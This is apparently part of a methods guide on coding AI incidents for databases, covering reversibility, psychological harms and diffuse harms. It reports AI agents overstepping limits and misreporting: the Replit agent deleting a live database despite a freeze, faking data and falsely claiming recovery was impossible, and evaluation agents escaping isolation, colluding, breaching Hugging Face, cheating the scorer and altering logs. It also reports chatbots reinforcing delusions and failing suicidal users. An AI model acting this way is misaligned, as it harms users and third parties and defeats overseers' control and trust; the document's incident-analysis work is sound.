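Disclosed data and sent messages score worse than deleted files because they are harder to undo. The pharmacy can reverse a deletion with one good copy, and it can check that the copy works. To reverse a leak, it would have to find and destroy every copy, including any that recipients have passed on, and people would still know what they had read. The stock agent's deletion therefore gets a 1, and its emails get a 2 at best, because a supplier may cancel a delivery before the correction arrives. An email that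 disclosed a patient's diagnosis would usually get a 3.

A password leak is only partly reversible. The owner can replace the password within minutes, which makes the leaked one useless, but this does not retrieve data that somebody copied while the old password still worked. The coder should enter the leaked password and the copied data as separate effects.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze". The table combines that account with The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

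| Field | Fake data | Deletion | Advice about recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used | Coding agent's editing tools | Database commands | Chat reply |
| Object affected | The app's data and test reports | Live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Lemkin's decision about what to try |
| Permission held | Could edit the app | Could change the live database | Could answer questions |
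| Instruction in force | Not to do it; Lemkin says he wrote this eleven times in capitals | Change nothing without approval | None reported |
| Permission exceeded | Against instructions | Against instructions | None |
| Effect | Hid bugs | Data unavailable | Lemkin thought that the data was gone |
| Detection | Lemkin, by July 18 | Lemkin, by July 18 | Lemkin, by July 19 |
| Recovery | Unknown | Rollback to an earlier version worked | Lemkin found that the advice was wrong |
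| Extent | Unknown | 1, as far as anyone has reported | 1 |
| By whom | Unknown | User | User |
| How quickly | Unknown | About a day | About a day |
| With what loss | Unknown | Any changes after the restored version; amount unknown | Time |

The agent had falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that rollback also reverses database changes. SFist (2025) reported that the company later confirmed the restoration and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". The sources agree that the data was restored, but they describe the method differently, as a rollback, a backup or a manual recovery.

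A coder who relied on the two main databases would misjudge whether the Replit agent's deletion was reversible. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as part of its reason for the classification. The AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 1152*, also reports significant data loss, although its description notes that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery. The OECD also writes that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, but in The Register's account, the agent fabricated data before the deletion, to cover up bugs. A coder could easily miss this difference without putting the actions in order.

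The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than its advice about the rollback. The model produced that explanation when Lemkin questioned it, so it can't establish the cause. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account.

The agent's access to the live database is better read as excessive than as granted by mistake, because it was part of the product's design. Replit's chief executive did write that the deletion "should never be possible", which might suggest a mistake. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. Lemkin also complained that he had no way to enforce a freeze, so the instruction field should also record that his instruction existed only as text the agent could ignore.

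Reversibility also depends on the user's permissions. According to Replit's current help page on data recovery, only people who can edit the database can restore it. A colleague with read-only access who discovered a deletion would have to ask someone with edit access to reverse it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The company meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

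The table follows OpenAI's technical report for the steps and the access.

| Action | Access | Effect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May, agents leave notes for each other in an internal software store | Granted by mistake: a shared login for installing software also let them leave notes | Agents pool their work | OpenAI cleared the board in early July, but agents had rebuilt it by July 8 |
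| From July 8, agents reach the internet through a software flaw | Never granted | Contact with outside services | The connection can be closed; anything already sent stays out |
| On July 10, agents find and share login details of Hugging Face users that were publicly exposed | Never granted | Agents can act through other people's accounts | The owners or Hugging Face can cancel the logins |
| From July 11 to 13, agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | Never granted | Hugging Face loses control of some systems and the secrecy of some data | Hugging Face can rebuild systems and replace credentials; the copying is at best partly reversible |

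Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and found no tampering with public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Strangers could have downloaded that data, which made recovery harder.

### When many agents act together

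Unlike in the Replit incident, the number of agents is uncertain because it depends on what counts as an agent. In its later timeline, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent", while METR counted each separate run of a model as an agent and arrived at about 700. It is sensible to record one incident and one collective, with separate counts for the agents that communicated and those that attacked, and a note on what counts as an agent. The model names also need care because METR and OpenAI use different abbreviations for what is evidently the same unreleased model. That model accounted for about 95 percent of the attackers, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

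The number of actions is also unreliable because it depends on the unit counted. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, a nearly threefold difference. The coder can keep the list short by starting a new entry only when the tool, object or permission changes, but agents working in parallel often change all three at once. In that case, the coder can group the agents' work by the access they gained and the party they affected, as the table does.

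Agents can pass access to one another. One agent found the Hugging Face logins and posted them, and others used them. If an agent receives a stolen password from another agent, the value is still "never granted", because nobody with the authority to grant that access has done so. But the coder should record which action first obtained the access, because a fix at that point would have prevented the later uses.

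The instruction field fits worst. The agents' original instructions were to solve each task through one specified flaw, and METR found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope. But the agents also sent each other requests and assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

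The field therefore needs a second field that records who gave the instruction and whether they had the authority to give it. Without it, a coder could enter "followed a specific instruction" for the agent that obeyed the "GO", and the action would look authorized. The correct coding records that the instruction came from another agent, which had no authority to give it, and that it conflicted with the original task.

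Logs may not accurately record what an agent did. METR found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, that agents had altered the record to show a different command from the one they ran. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The coder should therefore note whether the agent could alter its own log.

### When the event begins in a test

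In one evaluation, the agents' task was to break into an assigned target, but they attacked something else. Several fields are hard to code in this case because the agents did have permission to attack a target. The instruction field therefore has to record the permitted target as well as the permitted act.

OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products, so that it could measure what the models could do. The safeguard field needs another value, "disabled for testing", because neither "none in place" nor "bypassed" describes this. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

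MIT's timing variable is also hard to fill in. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, which suggests "before deployment", but GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and the victim's servers were in everyday use. Separate fields for where the event began (an evaluation) and where the harm occurred (a third party's live systems) would solve this. A coder who recorded only where it began might exclude the incident as a laboratory failure.

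The agents' aim is disputed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR agrees that the agents were cheating but concludes that they were trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, so its account is probably better, although METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. The cheating can be treated as confirmed and the narrower aim as probable.

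OpenAI and Hugging Face detected different parts of the incident on different dates. An OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as missed warnings. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

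OpenAI took one day or about eight weeks to trace the attack to its own agents, depending on the starting point. An incident record would preserve both figures if it gave separate dates for the first signal, the recognition of a problem, the identification of the system and the containment.

### Fields that stay empty

Public reports usually describe the effect and the object, because those are newsworthy. They much less often reveal the exact permission, the full instructions, the active safeguards, the first warning or the loss that remained after recovery. In August 2026, IST was still asking what the test prompts in the Hugging Face and similar cases had contained, and who else the incidents had affected. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what investigators should establish includes the models, the conditions, the safeguards and any collusion between agents. METR answered several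 of these questions in its Hugging Face investigation, but the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of the safeguards were outside the investigation's scope.

If each of the eight action fields is unknown in 30 percent of incidents, and the gaps are independent, only about 6 percent of incidents have a complete record (0.7⁸). The real share would be higher because gaps tend to occur together in badly documented cases. Even so, a study limited to complete records would consist mostly of incidents that led to a long company report or a lawsuit.

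Dropping the unknowns from a single field can also bias the result. Suppose that in 60 of 100 incidents an agent acted against instructions, and in the other 40 it obtained access nobody had given it. Users often quote the instruction the agent ignored, so coders can identify 45 of the 60 cases. Obtained access often shows up only in logs, so they identify 10 of the 40. Obtained access then makes up 18 percent of the 55 known cases, when its true share is 40 percent. An analyst should therefore publish the number of unknowns next to every percentage, along with the lowest and highest values the percentage could take if the unknowns were resolved.

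It also helps to record why a value is unknown. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model, so "withheld" would be more accurate than "unknown" for those details and would show a regulator what to request. Other unknown values become known later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown model, and later added dated updates to the same page. As with unidentified deepfake tools, editors can use the date of the last check to decide which entries to revisit.

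## Psychological, dependency and relational harms

Psychological harm may leave no trace outside a conversation and the user's own mind, whereas other people can inspect the damage when an agent deletes a database. In an invented example, two people use the same chatbot. One dies by suicide after telling the chatbot that she wants to die. The other believes for four months that his bank is hiding coded messages in his statements, and the chatbot agrees with him. He barely sleeps and stops speaking to his family, but he has no physical injury.

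| Scheme | The suicide | The four-month delusion |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Tangible harm event; one death | No field for psychological harm; at most detrimental content |
| OECD framework | Physical harm, probably psychological harm too | Psychological harm; an incident, because health includes mental health |
| MIT tracker | A high rating for physical harm, and a rating for psychological harm | A rating for psychological harm, at whatever level the language model chooses |
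| AIAAIC | Physical: loss of life | Psychological: over-reliance, perhaps isolation |

CSET's scheme has the largest gap. CSET points out that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment and therefore to a financial loss, which is tangible. If the second user gets a hospital bill, the coder can, oddly, record the bill but not the illness. To show why such harm is hard to verify, CSET describes a child who watches a violent video. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself. This example fits a brief upset better than it fits psychosis, because clinicians diagnose psychosis from what a person says and does, and a coder can check a diagnosis much as they would check a hospital's record of a broken arm.

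The MIT tracker rates the severity of psychological harm, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative does not publish definitions of the severity levels. People outside the project therefore cannot tell whether four months of delusion should rank above or below a single panic attack.

The ratings are also uncertain. In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20 percent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-level scale. The differences were more common in qualitative categories. Psychological harm was not yet a category, but it is a qualitative one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. On another page, it still says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

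Many of these cases never reach a coder. Mengesha and colleagues searched for 2025 incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matches in AIID, six of which concerned individual people. They also found 77 matches in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and entries about many cases at once. They conclude that such conversations rarely enter incident databases unless physical harm follows.

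### Six harms and their signs

Abercrombie and colleagues give the most detailed list of psychological harms among the main schemes. Its eleven values include addiction, isolation, manipulation and trauma, but none covers delusion. Some values overlap, since the definitions of both manipulation and over-reliance mention addiction as a result. They define "self-harm" as seeking out or sharing hurtful content about oneself, so a coder would have to enter an actual injury under physical harm.

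The categories below separate the harms that come up most often with chatbots. Each has a sign a coder can look for in a news story, court filing or clinical report.

| Harm | Definition | Observable sign | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Suicide, a suicide attempt, self-harm or immediate danger | Emergency treatment, a police welfare check, a death record | A sad or angry message |
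| Reinforced delusion | A fixed false belief that the chatbot supported or developed | Replies that affirm the belief, and a clinician's or relative's account of it | A delusion about AI |
| Dependence | Use that the person can't reduce although it is causing problems | Failed attempts to stop, lost sleep, missed school or work, severe distress without access | Long hours or affection for the chatbot |
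| Distress after a product change | Grief or another lasting reaction when a companion chatbot changes or disappears | A dated change, followed by symptoms that the user or a relative describes | Complaints about a lost feature |
| Sexual or manipulative contact with a minor | Sexual conversation, or pressure that exploits a child's trust or attachment | The messages, and evidence of the user's age | Adult content elsewhere on the service |
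| Damage to relationships | Withdrawal, separation or conflict linked to chatbot use | Ended contact, a move out of the home, an account from someone other than the user | One argument about screen time |

Unlike the other five categories, contact with a minor can be coded from the messages alone. The child may not show any distress until years later, so a coder who waited for a symptom would leave the incident out. Distress after a product change has the least evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) lists sudden shutdown among the risks that other researchers have raised, which is a reason to have the category but doesn't show how often people suffer from it.

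*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot as harms that can occur even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. These can also precede a delusion or a suicidal crisis, so coders should be able to select several harms for one person, each with its own evidence.

The article also argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, and that some users drift into a crisis over days or weeks. One incident date can't represent this, so the record needs at least three: the first known conversation, the first sign of harm, and the crisis or diagnosis, if there was one. For the man with the bank statements, the first sign might be the week he stopped sleeping. If the coder entered only the date of a later hospital admission, the record would show four months of harm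 as a single day.

Abercrombie and colleagues have coders mark every harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, or "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This works well for most news reports. But plaintiffs also state explicitly in their complaints that harm occurred, so a coder who followed the rule literally would mark an alleged harm as "actual".

### The chatbot's role and the source of the claim

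The OECD's reporting form has a field for how the system relates to the incident. Perset and colleagues define one of its values, "failure to act", as not detecting or responding to an issue that the system was expected to handle. Their example is a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions. Everyone expects a fraud detector to detect fraud, but people disagree about whether a general-purpose chatbot should recognize a suicidal user. A field for the chatbot's alleged role can avoid this dispute by describing the conversation:

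| Value | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Failed to intervene | The user expressed a clear risk, and the chatbot carried on without urging the user to get help |
| Reinforced | The chatbot agreed with a false or hopeless belief, or added to it |
| Encouraged | The chatbot urged a harmful act or presented it as a good choice |
| Supplied method information | The chatbot gave practical information about self-harm; the record notes only that it did so |
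| Discouraged outside help | The chatbot contradicted medical advice or steered the user away from family, friends or professionals |
| Intervened | The chatbot urged the user to get help or refused a dangerous request |
| Subject only | AI features in the person's delusion, but nobody has reported a harmful reply |
| Unknown; not assessed | The sources don't describe the replies; nobody has looked |

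The coder should select every value that applies, because a chatbot can offer a crisis line in one message and support a hopeless belief in the next. Leaving out "intervened" would make such a chatbot look the same as one that never offered help. The values do not rank severity, since months of reinforcement could do more damage than one encouraging sentence.

Coders record a chatbot's role in an incident separately from whether it caused the harm. A complete log can confirm that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but it can't show whether the user would have become ill anyway. If a single field covered both, coders would have to either play down a well-documented reply or overstate its effect.

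Each claim also needs a source:

- a plaintiff's complaint
- the user or a relative
- a clinician
- the company
- a journalist or researcher who read the conversation
- a court's or coroner's finding

This differs from the evidence grade, which describes the strength of the record. A psychiatrist, for example, is a very good source for a diagnosis but may know about the chatbot's role only from the patient's parents. The diagnosis and the chatbot's role would then have different sources and grades.

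### Clinical evidence on delusion

"AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, notes that the label is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, is the largest clinical study among recent work. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. From the records of 215,712 patients, they identified 73 whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of these patients. Another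 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to find recipes, and the other 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. A coder who searched only for "AI" and "delusion" would have mixed these 28 with the patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

Bergson and colleagues then sorted the 28 patients by how the chatbot interacted with the illness:

| Type | Meaning | Patients | Nearest role value |
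|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 | Reinforced |
| Object | Became the focus of the delusion | 6 | Subject only, unless the notes describe harmful replies |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 | None; this is a claim about cause |
| Coauthor | Developed a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 | Reinforced |
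| None of these | | 1 | Depends on the notes |

Two raters agreed on the type 83.3 percent of the time. If both used the types in roughly the final proportions, they would agree about 47 percent of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.68. That is respectable for such a difficult judgment, although 28 patients are too few for a precise estimate. The absence of any "coauthor" cases is weak evidence that they don't occur, because the raters worked from clinicians' notes, which may record that a patient talked to ChatGPT but are unlikely to show how a story developed over hundreds of messages.

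Of the 28 patients, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the neutral users and 29 percent of the patients with AI-related delusions. A first psychotic episode can follow years of other mental illness, so this difference does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Of the 28, 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least five of the first-episode patients must have had an earlier hospital stay (17 + 16 − 28) and at least 14 a history of medication (17 + 25 − 28).

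The timing is also weak evidence. Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of the 28 interactions appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They mention that model's documented flattery but caution that their design can't establish causation. More than half of the study period fell after the release, and chatbot use grew greatly during those months, so some increase would have been likely even if the models had not changed.

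The study covers one medical center, uses clinically unvalidated categories, and depends on clinicians asking about chatbots and recording the answers. The 28 patients are 0.013 percent of those receiving mental health care there, but the true share could be considerably higher.

### Evidence on dependence

There is more research on dependence than on psychosis, but it relies on different measures. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health, of which 36 dealt mainly with dependence and seven with psychosis. They report that problematic use, marked by emotional or social dependence and by withdrawal, correlates with symptoms of mental illness.

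This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Heavy use could worsen a person's symptoms, the symptoms could lead the person to use the chatbot more, or something else, such as a bereavement, could increase both. A survey that measures use and symptoms at the same time can't distinguish between them. Repeated measurements would help, and an experiment that varied how much people used a chatbot would help more.

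Studies also define dependence using questionnaires given to groups, while an incident coder usually has a relative's account of one person. Frequency of use is a poor substitute for a questionnaire score. In a spring 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52 percent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, so treating regular use as dependence would classify about half of them as dependent. Failed attempts to stop and the loss of sleep, schooling or friendships are better signs because they show that the use is harming the person.

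### Prior illness and other influences

A single patient's symptoms can have many possible causes. Shah and Morrin's 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. A chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. His diagnosis was a substance-induced manic episode, and Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. The coder can enter "reinforced" and "discouraged outside help" with some confidence, but should also list the substance as a cause.

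Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot that began three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever, a fast heartbeat and a week of cold symptoms and confusion, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively. The chat log is good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusions, but its role in causing the psychosis should remain coded as "possible" unless the doctors can rule out the alternatives.

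Some researchers and clinicians doubt that chatbots have much effect, because people who are already unwell are especially likely to seek them out. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents had used chatbots for mental health. Suppose the figure is 30 percent and chatbots have no effect. Among 1,000 people with a new psychosis, about 300 would still have used chatbots this way, and a few of their histories would look alarming in a news report. If 450 had used them, chatbots might have harmed the extra 150, or those people might have turned to chatbots because they were becoming ill. A person entering a manic episode may talk more to everyone, including a chatbot, so a sudden rise in messages can be an early symptom.

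To test this, researchers would need to know how many patients use chatbots for mental health and compare them with similar people who are well. The same article notes that such estimates are largely absent for clinical populations. The Vanderbilt study found no significant differences in psychiatric history among its three groups, but it included so few patients that it could easily have missed one.

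A user's vulnerability doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose a plausible but still unproven mechanism in which existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's tendency to agree and to invent facts. On this view, many users could have the same conversation without harm while a few became seriously ill. Selection can explain why the girl was using a chatbot, but not why the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers.

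The selection argument seems strong against inferring causation from a count of cases, but much weaker as a reason to leave the chatbot's role out of a record. Coders can accommodate both views by listing other influences, such as earlier illness, drugs, infection or bullying, using the same confidence values as for any other cause. For earlier illness, they should note whether a source documented it before the chatbot use began, because a later diagnosis could describe either a condition the person already had or one that developed during the conversations.

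### A lawsuit at filing and after settlement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February, after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. Her complaint, which included excerpts from the conversations, alleged that he had become dependent on the app and withdrawn from his ordinary life, that chatbots had held sexual conversations with him, and that a chatbot had encouraged him instead of getting him help when he wrote about suicide.

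According to the complaint, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder some months after he began using the app. The diagnosis doesn't show that he was ill beforehand or that the app made him ill.

In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a case, so the ruling is not a finding that the allegations were true. It should change the coded status of the lawsuit but not the fields for harm, role or cause. In a January 2026 story that Mengesha and colleagues cite, CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health.

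| Field | At filing, October 2024 | After the settlement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Confirmed: one death | Confirmed |
| Dependence | Alleged | Alleged |
| Damage to relationships | Alleged | Alleged |
| Sexual contact with a minor | Alleged; his age is confirmed | Alleged; his age is confirmed |
| Chatbot's role | Failed to intervene, encouraged: both alleged | Both alleged |
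| Source for the role | Plaintiff's complaint, with selected excerpts | Plaintiff's complaint, with selected excerpts |
| Chatbot as a cause of the death | Possible | Possible |
| Formal finding | None | None; the parties settled |
| Company's later action | New safety measures announced | Open-ended chats closed to users under 18 |

Fifteen months of litigation therefore changed very little in the record. The company's restriction on minors belongs in the field for later action, because a company may change a product to prevent harm, satisfy regulators or limit bad publicity, and the change alone doesn't reveal the motive. The settlement isn't an admission either, since companies may settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

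A complete log from the company could have confirmed or contradicted the alleged role, and his therapist's testimony could have clarified the other influences. A trial might have made both public. If the best-documented lawsuits are also the most likely to settle, their records will stay coded as "alleged" while weaker cases go to judgment. Analysts should therefore publish separate totals for alleged and confirmed roles, and shouldn't treat the confirmed cases as a representative sample.

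## Diffuse and cumulative harms

The Character.AI lawsuit concerned one boy, one app and a death with a known date. By contrast, if chatbots fill the web with plausible errors, or people stop trusting genuine photographs because fakes are common, the damage may be large, but no editor can identify when it happened or who was harmed.

### Why these harms fail the tests

Atherton and McGregor's five questions for AIID's editors are whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. For diffuse harms, the answer to several of these is usually no.

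Many small errors do not count as harm under the coding rules, even when they add up to a large loss. If a search assistant answers 10 million questions a day, gets 1 percent wrong, and each error wastes three minutes of a reader's time, readers lose 5,000 hours a day in total. But each affected reader has suffered only an ordinary inconvenience, which editors exclude.

Eroded trust does not satisfy the question about cause, even when the evidence is excellent. Suppose the share of adults who distrust genuine news video rises from 30 to 36 percent, and researchers prove that deepfakes caused the whole rise. Deepfakes would then be the reason for one in six cases of distrust (6/36), but nobody could tell which ones. Any particular distrustful adult would probably have felt the same without deepfakes. Eroded trust also fails CSET's requirement of a direct link.

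Cumulative harm can also have identifiable victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and that the harm has no clear end because many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as a single incident or as one incident per family. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a comparison of databases, lists a beginning and an ending date among AIID's fields and only a year among AIAAIC's. A case like this is better recorded with approximate beginning and ending dates than with one exact date.

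### Exclusion, issues, variants and populations

Excluding diffuse harms keeps a database checkable, since every record describes an event that a source reported. But readers may take the missing records as a sign that such harms are rare.

When a report doesn't qualify as an incident, AIID usually records it as an issue instead. McGregor and colleagues give the example of an article about deepfakes and internet relationships that lacked a specific case. When they proposed the category, AIID also had at least nine reports on facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints that would not qualify as an incident until a misidentification of a Palestinian became known. They acknowledge that the system's existence could already be seen as affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The issue category also fits poorly for a harm that researchers have already measured in a survey.

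A variant is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because text and image generators can produce thousands of similar failures, and editors don't have time to write a full record for each. They also wanted to collect many inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could use them for safety testing. Variants can record repeated events but not eroded trust, because each variant must itself be an event.

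The remaining option is to name a population or a shared interest as the harmed party. AIID's vocabulary now includes the tag "epistemic integrity", for incidents that make it materially harder for a bounded audience, institution or process to know or verify things. Voters who received a fake recording before a local election would be a bounded audience, but the general public is not. A coder who accepted "the general public" could add the tag to almost any fake video.

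| Collection | What it does with diffuse harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Records an issue by default, or an incident if the source describes a bounded episode | Measured harm ends up in a category for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light |
| AIAAIC | Requires a "sudden" event for an incident, but also holds issues | Slow harm can probably only be an issue |
| OECD | Includes a "circumstance or series of events" and harm to communities in its definition | The monitor works from clusters of news stories, so slow harm enters when the press covers it |
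| MIT tracker | Rates epistemic harm within each incident | It misses harm that builds up across incidents |

AIID's own practice may have changed. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database had chosen to index society-wide harms as incidents, although these were perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. The October 2026 guide by default excludes aggregate claims that editors can't break down into identifiable events. A researcher comparing the two periods could therefore find fewer society-wide incidents only because editorial practice changed.

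### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. The answer depends on what the count is for. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's scaffold cuts the same warning off the same leaflet for three weeks:

| Unit | Count | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
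| News reports | 9 | Press attention |
| Faults in one deployment | 1 | Problems that somebody has to fix |
| Wrong answers | 400 | How often the assistant failed |
| Customers who took a wrong dose | 12 | How often people relied on it |
| Customers injured | 2 | Physical harm |

The first two units are easy to confuse. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 AIID reports on 815 incidents, about 4.7 reports per incident. It calls the 475 reports in its test set "variants", although most reports are further accounts of an event already in the database.

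Atherton and McGregor's guide sensibly counts the many outputs of an influence operation as one incident if the source presents them as one bounded operation with common actors, infrastructure, objectives and response. Activities with different operators, targets, periods or chains of events are separate incidents. Editors may also give one part of a campaign its own record if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence, but they shouldn't create a record for every post.

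The same approach works for repeated outputs of a model. The default should be one incident for each fault in each deployment, with separate fields for the number of outputs, people affected and people injured. The coder should open another record in these cases:

- another company's product has the same fault
- somebody fixed the fault and it later returned
- the harm arose in a different way
- one person's case has its own well-documented consequence or response

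The pharmacy's three weeks would be coded as one incident with 400 outputs. If an injured customer sued, she could have a linked record, and analysts would then need to count her injury only once. If a second pharmacy used the same assistant and leaflet, its failures could be coded as a variant of the first incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed a numbering system for variants, in which AIID:500.2 would be variant 2 of incident 500.

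The definition of "the same system" should include a version number. Two bad answers from "ChatGPT" three years apart probably came from different models, so it would be safer to link them as related incidents than to record one as a variant of the other.

### A composite narrative in the OECD's monitor

A composite narrative is an entry that reports a statistic, warning or study about many cases. A clear example is the OECD monitor's entry of August 29, 2026, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which covers the Loss of Control Observatory's July figures.

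The monitor's language model classified the news story as an incident because the story described "multiple realized harms", including "injury to persons via cyberattacks". The model listed the affected parties as consumers and the general public, the harm types as public interest and psychological, and the systems' tasks as chatbots and content generation. These values describe a mixture of more than 300 events and may not fit any one of them. Under AIID's rules, editors would classify such a story as an issue unless they could identify individual events and record those.

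The entry distorts counts by recording hundreds of reported events as one and dating July's events to the end of August. It also double-counts any event that the monitor had already recorded separately. Using the summary's figure of 300 instead would not fix this, because the total would then include events that nobody has checked against the OECD's definition.

A composite narrative should have its own record type, with fields for the statistic, the period and population it covers, and its source. Coders can link the record to individual incidents but should leave it out of incident totals.

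### Asking a monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues propose measuring such harms by asking a precise question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The four parts, which they call SORT, are the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur) separately and compares two periods.

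Direct measurement is the best evidence for either estimate. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and failing that asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The trends then determine the classification:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
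| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too flat or uncertain, the result is "unclassifiable".

Their main case study concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count the conversations in 2024 and in 2025 in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user was later injured.

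Their search of AIID found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The assessed harm count rose much more, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite narratives account for the jump: an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement shouldn't be in the harm count, because it describes opportunities for harm, and the chatbot may have responded well to those users.

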